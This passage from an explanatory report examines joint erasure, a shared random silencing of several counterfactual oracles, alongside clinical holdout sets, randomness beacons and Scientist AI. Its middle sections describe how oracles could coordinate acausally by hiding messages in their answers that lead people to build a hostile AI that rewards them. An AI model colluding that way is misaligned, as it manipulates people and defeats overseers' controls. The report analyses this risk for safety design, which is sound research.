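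Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for situations where there is too little data to tell the two probabilities apart. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were not enough when the probabilities were nearly equal. This is tolerable for numerical forecasts, because the leaks that are hardest to find usually cause the least bias. But if an oracle writes long texts, a leak too small to detect could still determine which of many equally accurate answers it gives.

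## Does joint erasure hold against oracles that cooperate without communicating?

The no-influence proof rules out only causal connections, in which a resold copy, a market price or some other leak physically carries an oracle's answer to the outcome. Two oracles that reason alike might still coordinate without communicating, since each can work out what the other will do. In November 2019, Armstrong argued that counterfactual oracles could coordinate in this way to raise each other's scores at people's expense. Joint erasure blocks the deal he described, but only among oracles in the erased set, and only if they believe the set is complete.

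### Two puzzles about choosing

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who can't communicate must each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* explains that a player who considers only what a choice will cause always defects. A superrational player who knows that the other reasons identically expects both to make the same choice, and so cooperates, because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Acausal trade is the same kind of bargain between agents who may have no contact.

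Counterfactual mugging, the puzzle behind hostile AIs that reward hidden answers, adds a coin toss. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), someone who loses a fair toss is asked for $100. Had they won, they would have received $10,000, but only if they would have paid after losing. Paying gains nothing once the coin has landed, but before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay, because the payment can't cause the prize. An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays, because it picks the policy that looked best before the toss.

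A symmetric version is closer to the oracles' situation. A perfectly accurate predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. Two counterfactual oracles could make a similar exchange while giving up even less, because an oracle earns nothing anyway in an episode where people have read its answer.

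### Armstrong's argument

The argument needs six premises.

1. Each oracle earns a score only when its own answer goes unread.
2. The oracles have separate draws, so in most of the episodes that grade one of them, people read the other's answer.
3. An answer can contain a message that leads its readers to build a hostile AI, which gains control of the outcome before the prediction window closes.
4. That AI gives the other oracle a perfect score, provided the other's hidden answer contained a matching message.
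5. Including the message costs an oracle little of its ordinary score.
6. Each oracle decides as if its own choice settled the other's.

Both oracles therefore include the message. If people read only one answer, the AI rewards the oracle whose answer stayed hidden. With a 1% chance of hiding each answer, people read both in about 98% of episodes. In those episodes, they build the AI and it rewards neither oracle.

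Let G be what an oracle gains when the AI rewards it, and C what the message costs when both answers stay hidden. If each answer is hidden with probability e, the deal pays when

G > C × e / (1 − e)

With 1% coins, the gain only has to exceed one ninety-ninth of the loss. Whether superrational oracles would make such a deal would depend on how they decide, what rewards they receive and what other precautions people take. Armstrong didn't conclude that they would do so automatically.

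Premise 6 is stronger than the argument needs. Two oracles that reason only causally have no reason to start the deal, because each takes the other's answer as given. But if one oracle commits itself to including the message, and the other can inspect its code, the second knows that a matching message will earn it a perfect score in nearly all its graded episodes. It then has a causal reason to join. Armstrong therefore thought it unsafe to rely on making one's own oracle a causal reasoner, since other people's oracles may reason differently.

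### What a shared coin removes

Joint erasure removes premise 2. When an oracle is graded, nobody has read the other oracle's answer, so the message in that answer can't have produced an AI to reward the oracle being graded.

Suppose an honest forecast scores 0.80, a forecast with the message scores 0.79, and a reward from the AI is worth 1. Then the expected scores in a graded episode are as follows.

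| Chance that people read the other answer | Both honest | Both include the message |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (separate 1% coins) | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.811 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.792 |
| 0% (joint erasure) | 0.80 | 0.790 |

With these figures, the deal is worth making if the chance is above about 4.8%, so a shared coin would still prevent it even if operators occasionally missed the coin. The coin also prevents recruitment, because even if an oracle knows that its partner is committed to the message, the partner's message has no effect in the episodes used for training.

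The other premises are unchanged, and premise 5 is the weakest. As with leaks, if an oracle writes long texts and loses nothing by including the message, even a tiny chance that people read the other answer makes the deal worthwhile for it.

Joint erasure deals more completely with a version of the problem in which the oracles don't bargain. A commenter on Armstrong's argument imagined one oracle that forecasts share prices and another that forecasts crop yields, each simulating a world without its own answer. In the share-price oracle's simulation, people still read the crop forecast, which leads to a hostile AI. That AI then arranges share prices so that an accurate forecast of them would lead to the same AI. The crop oracle's simulation works the same way with the roles reversed. Both forecasts are honest and each confirms the other, so making the oracles causal or short-sighted doesn't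 help. Under joint erasure, both oracles predict the silent world, where nobody has read either forecast, so the loop never starts.

### An oracle that doubts it is alone

According to a later comment in the same discussion, neither using a single global erasure event nor building only one oracle is enough unless the oracle is sure that this has been done. An unsure oracle could output a message that leads to an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same.

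With the scores above, the oracle expects to gain from this deal whenever it believes there is more than a 4.8% chance of earning such a reward from an oracle outside the set. This belief can cause harm even if it is false. If there is no other oracle, people still read the message in 99% of episodes and build an AI that has nobody to reward.

One respondent found this alarming even for an oracle asked about tomorrow's weather. The oracle could answer with an argument for rewarding all oracles, hoping that others in its position would do the same. The respondent suggested that the problem might appear early in the development of oracles, because ignorance about other oracles makes it worse.

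The response was that such a message works only if it produces a hostile AI within the required time and nobody reads the other oracle's answer. The chance of both seemed fairly low at first, though it would depend on how many digits an answer has. Even with separate 1% coins, if only one message in a hundred would produce an AI in time, the chance of a reward is about 1%, and the honest forecast scores better.

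The doubter then asked why an AI was necessary, since a sufficiently convincing argument might persuade people to reward the oracles directly. People could do this sooner than they could build an AI, so short prediction windows would protect less against it. The reward would still have to go only to oracles that gave the argument, because otherwise an honest oracle would receive it too.

An oracle that doesn't know whether it has partners also doesn't know what they want. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that for any partner one might imagine, there are arbitrarily many rivals who would want something else. The mugging puzzle shows how this can undo a bargain. Add a second predictor, who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused the first. If p is the probability of meeting the second predictor instead of the first, a policy of paying is better only when

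4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p

so p has to be below about a third. The objection is persuasive for wholly unknown partners. It is much weaker for two copies of one commercial model, which have the same training and the same scoring rule, and can guess fairly well what would benefit the other.

It is uncertain whether training would produce an oracle that reasons this way. Under joint erasure, a message that lowers the score by 0.01 does so in every graded episode, so gradient descent should remove it. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces causal reasoning by default, because the outcomes in training are the same whatever the oracle predicts. They add that a clever acausal oracle would behave like a causal one on those examples and differ only where it stood to benefit.

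### Answers from before the silence

Armstrong's set leaves out answers that people read before the prediction window opened, because the earlier oracles had no reason to make them harmful, but they do have a reason if they cooperate without communicating.

A commenter in *Oracle paper* described how. An oracle considering a harmful answer might conclude that earlier oracles, reasoning similarly in similar situations, had probably given one too. In symbols, with K for the harmful answer,

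P(an earlier oracle gave K | this oracle gives K) > P(an earlier oracle gave K)

The oracle's choice changes its best guess about the past, not the past itself. But if an earlier harmful answer would by now have led to an AI that rewards K, giving K looks attractive even to an oracle that cares only about the current episode. Rubi and Johannes likewise warn that acausal reasoning can cancel the benefit of short-sightedness. An oracle may accept a worse prediction now because doing so is evidence that its past and future copies are helping it in the same way.

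Suppose the AI appears 5 days after people read the message and prediction windows last 30 days. An oracle answers on day 10, the shared coin hides its answer, and all oracles fall silent. If people read a harmful answer on day 7, the silence comes too late to stop the AI from appearing on day 12, well inside the window. Operators could wait longer after publishing one batch of answers before asking for the next, but daily forecasts would then be impossible.

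This deal might collapse by itself, because the first oracle in a series has no predecessor to help it and so gains nothing from the message. If every oracle knows its place in the series, the second can infer that the first was honest, the third can infer the same about the second, and so on. Armstrong counts oracles outside one another's episodes as safe, unless they don't know which oracle they are. Such an oracle might choose the policy that is best for all its copies, which could be to include the message.

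Armstrong's remedy is to tell the oracle which box it is in, what time it is and which question it is answering, and to have it act as if this were true even if it isn't. A commenter doubted that this would work for an ordinary trained network. A distant superintelligence simulating the oracle could feed it the same words, so the oracle couldn't tell from them where it is. The assumption would have to be built into the oracle from the start.

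### Rejecting every deal

Armstrong had already devised a general way to break acausal trade, but he said it would not work on these oracles. *Acausal trade barriers* explains the method using two agents that have no contact, one of which values paperclips and the other staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. If they reason identically, both make ten for the other.

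To prevent this, Armstrong subtracts from each agent's reward the amount it could have expected if nobody had ever switched it on. The paperclip agent would have received its ten paperclips anyway, because the staple agent can't tell whether it exists. The trade is therefore worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the paperclip agent, while a paperclip it makes for itself is worth 1 − 0 = 1. The same is true for the staple agent and its staples, so both agents stop trading.

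The method works only if the partner can't find out whether an oracle exists or what it wrote. A hostile AI built because of one oracle's answer is in the same world as the other oracle, so it can probably look up what that oracle wrote. It rewards only an oracle that exists and included the message, which leaves nothing to subtract. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, compares playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy in the next universe with playing against one in the next room. The method succeeds in the first case but fails in the second, because players in neighboring rooms interact after they have decided.

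In December 2019, Armstrong proposed a different method, which makes a counterfactual oracle reject all deals. The oracle first supposes that it and every copy or simulation of it give some fixed default answer, and works out how other oracles would respond. It then holds those responses fixed and chooses the answer that would cause the best result for it. A default answer contains no message, so the other oracle gains nothing by including one and answers honestly. The first oracle's best reply is then honest too. Armstrong thought this would be safe if all but one of the counterfactual oracles used the method.

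An opponent can exploit the second step by committing to include its message whatever happens, which makes joining in the oracle's best reply. The oracle would have to recognise this commitment as a bargaining tactic, even when the opponent's designer built it in. Armstrong also expected an AI with this decision rule to design successors without it, so developers would have to make sure the rule survived training.

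Rejecting deals doesn't restore no-influence either. Suppose that, in the running example, the default is a blank and two oracles have separate 1% coins. The first supposes that its own answer is blank and concludes that the second would answer 6. Its best reply is then 7.78, as it was for the first of two oracles in a re-asking chain. The oracles aren't conspiring, but the forecast is still wrong by almost 1.8. A shared coin gives the right answer whichever decision theory the oracles use, provided the set is complete.

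### Supposing silence instead of imposing it

The commenter who described the two simulating oracles also proposed a fix. Each oracle should suppose that its own algorithm outputs nothing wherever it runs, including in copies of the oracle and in other systems' predictions of it. This supposition is a logical counterfactual, because the algorithm does output something. The commenter compared it to running a very detailed simulation of the world and changing the result to 7 whenever anything in it computes the millionth digit of pi. Mathematics books in the simulation would then give that digit as 7.

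The claim that this works for any number of oracles is argued by induction. A single counterfactual oracle is safe. With two, each predicts what would happen if it were silent, which leaves only the other, a single safe oracle. With three, each leaves a safe pair, and so on.

In the firm example, a single oracle answers 6. Two oracles that run different algorithms both answer 7.8, because each forecasts the outcome as if it were silent and people read the other's answer of 6. The answers rise as more oracles are added, as they did along the stopping chain, and reach 10.45 with ten. The induction establishes that no oracle's forecast depends on itself, which removes the self-referential loop, but it doesn't rule out this drift.

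If all the oracles run the same algorithm, supposing that it outputs nothing means supposing that they are all silent, so every oracle answers 6. This reasoning achieves joint erasure without using any silent days. The answer depends heavily on what counts as the same algorithm, though. Two companies might start from one network and train it further on their own data. Their oracles would answer 6 if they still recognised each other as copies, and 7.8 otherwise.

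Another participant objected that one oracle's silence doesn't imply that the other knows about it. If the second oracle still expects people to read the first one's usual answer, it isn't behaving like a single oracle, and the induction fails at its first step. For the firm, both forecasts then return to 10.5. The objection doesn't affect exact copies, because their answers are blank whatever they know. Armstrong's two-step method drew much the same objection.

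The proposer replied that the oracle could search its simulation for every process with the same logical structure as itself and delete the outputs of those processes, including the other oracle's attempts to predict it. That would require an extremely detailed simulation and a reliable test for whether two computations are the same. The proposer admitted that it might be hard to formally define what counts as a computation.

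A variant from a later discussion avoids some of this by supposing that every oracle with the same objective gives people a blank. All such oracles answer 6, even if their algorithms differ. The variant's author preferred to build the supposition into the goal, because a design that impairs an AI's thinking is "just begging to be broken". Rubi and Johannes also think a counterfactual objective would be much easier to implement than an oracle unaware of its own existence. Such an oracle might infer that it exists simply from the fact that machines can make predictions. They would still prefer the unaware oracle if someone could build it, since an AI that doesn't know it can affect the world is easier to keep safe.

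Forecasts that suppose silence are hard to check, because supposing it produces no real silent episodes to grade them against. Rubi and Johannes warn that without outside verification, training may favour imaginary worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones. Developers could use a shared coin to train the forecasts and rely on the supposition only for copies that the coin can't control.

The two methods don't fit together perfectly. Taken literally, "wherever the algorithm runs" includes past runs, so the supposition also erases the oracle's past answers. That would end any deal with its predecessors, but the oracle would then be forecasting a world in which it had never answered anyone. For the city that depends on its navigation apps, the oracle would predict a 35-minute commute, as if the city had never had the apps, while commutes in the silent episodes used for grading take 50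 minutes.

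## Could joint erasure be run on predictors in use today?

Nobody appears to have published a test of joint erasure on AI predictors. Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a simulation of 26 companies, but with only one oracle. Statisticians have proposed withholding hospital risk scores from some patients for much the same reason, and large websites already withhold new features from some users. These examples give some idea of which parts of the scheme would be practical.

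### Patients without a score

A clinical risk score estimates a patient's chance of an event such as a stroke. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, the treatment lowers their risk, and a score retrained on the resulting records underestimates their risk without treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat people in proportion to their scores, retraining can settle on a score of 30%. Doctors then treat that person only mildly, which leaves the risk at 30% and confirms the score.

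The proposed remedy is a holdout set. Before each update, the developers randomly choose some patients to receive no score, and doctors treat these patients as they would if the score did not exist. The developers then fit the next version only to these patients' records. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't take their place, because the score may be why their doctors didn't treat them.

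This is close to erasure for a single oracle, with patients in place of episodes. The main difference is that the draw comes first and the held-out patients never get a score, even a hidden one. That is harmless for a simple statistical model fitted to finished records, but an oracle that might detect which cases will train it would have to answer before the draw.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how many patients to hold out from a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or 400,000 women per update. Using synthetic data, they estimated that the best holdout set has 10,271 women, or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same total of cases (8,164 instead of 8,172). By their figures, going without the score would cause at most a few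 dozen extra cases among the women held out.

They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the total cost of this approach can grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N people, while the cost of keeping an old score, or of retraining it on treated patients, grows at least in proportion to N. Holdout sets therefore compare better with these alternatives in large populations, where a smaller share of patients is enough to train the score.

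In this design, the score can still influence held-out patients, because doctors may learn how it behaves and apply what they learn to patients who don't have one. Investors' memory of old forecasts creates a similar problem. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning separate doctors to the two groups. Another option is to give held-out patients a score based only on expert opinion, without telling doctors which patients these are, much like publishing a fixed substitute forecast during a silence.

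*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares two real models to examine whether holdout sets, then "not yet standard", are acceptable. SPARRA is a Scottish score, updated monthly, that estimates a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners treat it as one factor among many, so withholding it does little immediate harm, and a holdout set could be justified. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes and alerts staff to possible cases. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set unacceptable there, even with consent, because a missed warning could kill someone.

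Asking for volunteers doesn't solve the problem, because volunteers differ from other people, and the retrained score would be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. The choice is also hardest when the stakes are high, because if going without a score is dangerous, a bad score usually is too.

### Several models in one hospital

An ordinary holdout set hides only one model's scores, which may not be enough. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, SPARRA's developers had to consider that general practitioners could already see version 3 when version 4 was introduced. Doctors acting on version 3 could change the outcomes recorded for version 4.

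In October 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues published a simulation of such effects in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. It used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two health systems, in New York and Boston. It tested two models, one predicting death and the other acute kidney injury. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations.

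| Situation | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the mortality model once after doctors have used it | It loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| Developers build a mortality model after doctors have used the kidney model | It loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| Doctors use both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model correctly doesn't flag. HealthDay adds that the researchers measured the first loss with sensitivity fixed at 90%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the model flags.

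The third situation is the closest to two oracles that answer together. Although the two models predict different things, one can still affect the outcome that the other predicts. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* (2023) explains that treatment prompted by one model's sepsis warning may also prevent a death that another model is supposed to predict. Joint erasure therefore has to cover every model whose warnings change the outcome.

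Vaid recommends that health systems record which patients machine-learning predictions have affected. Operators would need such records to identify the outcomes that none of the predictors influenced. But if nearly every patient has a score from some model, the records will identify little or no clean data, and someone will have to create it.

A hospital network could run joint erasure on its current predictors by using one random draw to hide all their scores for the same patients. Suppose it has a kidney model and a mortality model, and wants 2% of 130,000 admissions to go without scores. A shared draw leaves 2,600 patients with neither score, while separate 2% draws for each model leave only about 52. Suppose also that similar patients have a 20% risk of death when doctors see no score and a 16% risk when doctors act on the kidney score. With separate draws, 98% of the patients used to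 train the mortality model still have kidney scores, so it learns a risk of about 16.1% instead of the 20% it would learn with a shared draw.

Some hospital networks already manage several predictors. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes models that predict discharge, intensive-care risk, death and where patients go after discharge. Hundreds of staff in seven hospitals use them. Such a network could use one random draw to decide whether to hide all of a patient's scores, without negotiating with a rival. But patients would still share beds and nurses, so a forecast that speeds up one patient's discharge can change another's care.

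### Users who never get the new features

Large websites come closer to using a shared coin. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) describes an initiative at LinkedIn that included more than 100 experiments over several months. The company kept the same 2% of members out of every experiment to measure the experiments' combined effect. If each experiment had instead left out its own random 2%, almost certainly no member would have avoided them all.

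LinkedIn's purpose was different, because it wanted to compare two groups rather than train a predictor on the untreated one. A more important difference is how long people stay in the group. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes long-running holdout groups whose members never get new features. *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023) argues that such a group is the wrong comparison for a system that changes constantly. In marketing, for example, a company can use the group to compare its messages with never having sent any, but not to measure what the latest change achieved.

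The same choice arises with oracles, between people who have never read a forecast and a new group of regular readers each time. People who have never read a forecast have no old ones to remember, but their habits differ from those of regular readers, as with residents of the city that never had navigation apps, where the commute took 35 minutes. Drawing a new group each time would measure what happens when forecasts stop for people who normally rely on them, as joint erasure does, but those people would remember earlier forecasts.

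Websites can also control some of the connections between people. *Network Experiments* describes a design in which a feature that works between two users stays off if either of them is in the holdout group. With 10% of users in the holdout group, the other users in a small experiment therefore get the new feature on only about 90% of their connections. But nobody can switch off the connection that a market price creates between an investor who has read no forecast and all the investors who have.

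Even inside one company, holdout groups are hard to use well. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that teams often leave long-term holdouts running and eventually end them without learning anything. Operators who withhold forecasts would need to know in advance which predictor they will train on each resulting outcome.

### One person at a time, or one date at a time

Hospitals and websites can hide predictions from some people and not others because each person has a separate outcome. Write m_i for everything that person i, or that person's doctor, reads from the predictors. If person i's outcome is

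F_i = f(W_i, m_i)

then making m_i blank is enough for no-influence, whatever other people read. A firm's profit, a share price and an election result are different. Each has a single value that depends on what everyone reads:

F = f(W, m_1, m_2, ..., m_n)

The predictors have no influence on the outcome only if all the messages are blank at once. In the running example, suppose the operators always hide both oracles' forecasts from a random 2% of investors, who hold 2% of the money. The other 98% still see the forecasts and move the profit, so the oracles' forecasts settle at 10.28 instead of 6. Looking only at the 2% doesn't help, because they own shares in the same firm as the other investors, and the firm has only one profit.

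How an operator can randomize for a given question depends on whether one person's outcome would change if somebody else had read a forecast. If it wouldn't, the operator can randomize by person. If it would change only when the reader is in the same hospital or town, the operator can randomize by place, as in cluster experiments. If it could change no matter who read the forecast, the operator can randomize only by date.

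This determines how fast an oracle can learn. The figures below assume a 1% chance of erasure and prediction windows of at most a day for the hospital and traffic forecasts.

| Question | What the operators can silence separately | Silent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Will this woman develop pre-eclampsia? (80,000 pregnancies a year) | Each woman | 800 a year |
| How many patients will lack a bed tomorrow? (seven hospitals) | Each hospital on each day | 26 a year |
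| How long will the commute into one city take? | The whole city on each day | 4 a year |
| Who will win a national election held every four years? | Each election | 1 in 400 years |

Asking more questions about the same election doesn't produce more silent elections. Pooling countries would help somewhat. If 50 countries took part each year, there would be one silent election every two years on average, but an oracle would then have to learn about one electorate from the reactions of others. A national election is probably the worst case for joint erasure, because elections are infrequent, the public is large and many other forecasts circulate.

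In most cases, a prediction about one person can also affect others. If a SPARRA score leads a general practitioner to give one patient extra appointments, another patient may have to wait. The two kinds of question therefore differ in degree, and some influence remains when an operator randomizes by person.

Randomizing by date also changes who goes without a forecast. A holdout set gives some patients less information than others. A silent day treats everyone alike, but it withholds forecasts even from people who would never have agreed to go without them.

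Health researchers already randomize dates in stepped-wedge trials, in which hospitals or practices start using a model at different, randomly chosen times until all of them have it. Chislett and colleagues mention one in Wales that tested a model for emergency admissions. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, only a handful of cluster-randomized or stepped-wedge trials provide rigorous evidence about deployed models. Stepped-wedge trials randomize when a service starts, whereas joint erasure interrupts a service that people already use.

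### A coin that rivals can share

If one company runs all the oracles, it can make the draw itself. Independent developers need a random number that none of them controls, and the proposal for a common random number generator leaves open how to provide one. They could use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has operated one.

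A day of forecasting could then run as follows.

1. The developers publish the rule in advance. It lists the oracles and the prediction windows, names the beacon, and states which numbers mean erasure.
2. By 11:00, each developer seals its oracle's answer and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it.
3. At noon, the beacon publishes its number.
4. If the number doesn't mean erasure, the developers release their answers. If it does, every answer stays sealed until the longest window closes. The developers then open their commitments, and the grader scores the answers.

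A commitment lets a developer fix an answer without revealing it. The developer adds a long secret random string to the answer and puts both through a hash function, which produces a short code. Nobody can work out the answer from the code, and the developer can't later find a different answer that fits the same code. The random string is necessary because a forecast may have only a few thousand plausible values, and without the string anyone could compute the code for each value and see which one matched.

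The draw has to come after the commitments because developers as well as oracles could use advance notice of a silence. A developer who knew at 10:00 that forecasts would stop at noon could sell clients a longer-range forecast at 10:30, or leave its oracle out of the day's batch. The commitments also prevent a developer from replacing a hidden answer once the outcome is known, which it would be tempted to do if it planned to advertise its oracle's score.

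Taking the random number from an outside beacon prevents the developers from manipulating it. If they made the number themselves, each contributing a secret part, the last one to reveal its part could work out the result before the others. If it disliked the result, it could claim a technical fault and force a new draw. Doing this once whenever erasure came up would cut the chance of a silence from 1% to 0.01%. A beacon's operator might still learn the number early and trade on it, but the developers could reduce that risk by combining several beacons.

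Commitments prove that an answer was fixed before the draw, but they can't prove that nobody used it afterwards, and better cryptography wouldn't change that. A developer always has access to its own oracle, so it could tell its trading desk the sealed forecast. The answer would then reach the market even though the commitment was never opened.

### What a developer gains by breaking a silence

A developer could profit by breaking a silence, because a forecast is worth most when nobody else has one. Suppose ten developers take part in a silence, and the clean data it produces is worth $1 million to each of them. If one of them secretly sells forecasts during the silence, it earns $3 million. This spoils the data for all ten, destroying $10 million of value, but the seller bears only $1 million of that loss and comes out $2 million ahead.

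The other nine developers face the same calculation. If all ten sell forecasts, competition lowers their earnings, perhaps to $300,000 each, and nobody gets clean data, so each is worse off than if none had sold. The developers are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever their oracles are like.

A deposit that a developer forfeits if caught breaking the silence could change the incentives. If the deposit is D dollars and the chance of being caught is c, breaking the silence doesn't pay as long as c × D is more than $2 million. D has to exceed $4 million if the chance of detection is 50%, and $20 million if it is 10%. Deposits would work much better against public sales, which are easy to detect, than against private trades based on a sealed forecast, which may look like any other trade.

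Expelling an offender, the usual punishment in voluntary agreements, would backfire. The expelled developer could publish during every later silence, and its forecasts would contaminate everyone else's training. Staying out also becomes more profitable as more developers join, because an outsider can publish while they are silent. A regulator with power over all the developers could prevent this, at least within one country. Without a regulator, competition authorities might also question an agreement between rivals to withdraw their products on the same day.

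Some developers would reveal a sealed prediction for better reasons. Chislett and colleagues point out that doctors have a duty to consider an accurate risk score if one is available for their patient. An operator who holds a sealed warning of a bed shortage faces a similar duty. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes the same difficulty in a related scheme, where a decision maker gets accurate forecasts by sometimes choosing actions at random. People often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action just because a random draw selected it.

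### How widely do people use AI predictors?

*From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model has been deployed across hundreds of US hospitals. When researchers tested the model at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

An inaccurate model can still contaminate other models' data, since doctors may act on its alerts. The result also weakens the objection to withholding scores from some patients, because doing so does less harm if the score misses most cases. But the result comes from one centre and doesn't show that other hospitals could safely switch the model off.

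Intensive care has been slower to adopt such tools. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* reports that health-care systems still make limited use of prognostic models, although researchers have developed many. This may help joint erasure, because it is easier to agree on a common draw before doctors depend on several models. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise urge developers to plan, before deploying a score, how they will update it.

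It is much less clear how many people act on AI forecasts of prices, profits or elections. Even with a reliable count, we couldn't tell whether those forecasts need joint erasure, because a single investment fund acting on a forecast may move a small company's share price.

### Do newer designs have a rule for several predictors?

Most research on several predictors does not try to predict the silent world. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews work on several models that influence the same population. Much of that work looks for a stable equilibrium, which for the firm could be the wrong answer of 10.39.

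*Joint Scoring Rules* does propose a rule for several predictors at once, based on zero-sum competition. It is designed for forecasts of what would follow from each action a decision maker might take. The idea is easy to try on the firm. Suppose two oracles publish o1 and o2, investors act on the mean, and each oracle's reward is its own score minus the other's. The first oracle's reward is then

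(o1 − o2) × (8.4 − 0.4 × (o1 + o2))

If the second answers 10.5, this equals −0.4 × (o1 − 10.5)², so the first does best by answering 10.5 too. Neither predictor gains by making the profit more predictable, because that would help the other equally. The competition therefore removes a reason to manipulate and needs no silent days, but it leads to the self-confirming answer, 10.5, rather than 6.

Scientist AI, the best-developed recent proposal for a predictor without goals, has no rule like joint erasure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes it as a system with no persistent goals. Having no such goals would help against deliberate steering but not against drift between honest predictors. Bengio and colleagues state the newer version's safety guarantee for only one predictor.

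In their design, a single Predictor handles its own influence by treating each answer it could publish as an intervention and forecasting what would follow. If several answers would come true once published, separate code called the Scaffold chooses between them by written criteria that people can audit, such as which answer carries the least predicted harm. For the bank with self-confirming announcements of 10%, 60% and 90%, that criterion would presumably select 10%.

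With two newspapers, each one's choice of forecast depends on what the other announces. If one announces 10%, the other announces 90%, and depositors respond to the average, the chance of a run is about 48%, so both forecasts are wrong. If both Scaffolds followed the same rule and could rely on each other to do so, both could announce 10%. A shared rule could prevent a panic, but we still wouldn't learn the risk of a run when neither newspaper publishes a forecast.

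A similar problem could affect predictors that supervise other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as a supervisor that estimates the consequences of proposed actions, and mentions an AI agent proposing to deploy a software patch. Suppose two companies' supervisors check the same patches, and developers train each on records from when the other was blocking most dangerous patches. Both would learn that dangerous patches rarely do damage, and both might then let one through.

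The Scientist AI design already withholds an answer if the predicted harm from releasing it is too high, and instead outputs a symbol meaning that it makes no prediction. These blanks can't serve as erasures, because they occur mainly in dangerous situations and often while other predictors are still publishing. But developers could add a shared random draw at the same step that silences all the predictors on some days. Bengio and colleagues allow a later training run to include outcomes observed after deployment as ordinary records, so later predictors could learn from the silent days what happens when no predictor publishes anything.

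Heitzig has a different rule for choosing among self-confirming answers, which also needs this information. Under this rule, the oracle reports a range instead of a single number. If people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the numbers in it would, the range runs from the outcome without an answer to the self-confirming answer that repeated questioning would reach. For the firm, that is 6 to 10.5. Only the published answer is followed by an outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how the oracle should learn about answers it never gives. Silent episodes would supply the lower end of the range, but with two oracles, both have to be silent. If the second keeps publishing 10.5 while the first is silent, the firm earns 10.5 and the first oracle's range shrinks to that single number.
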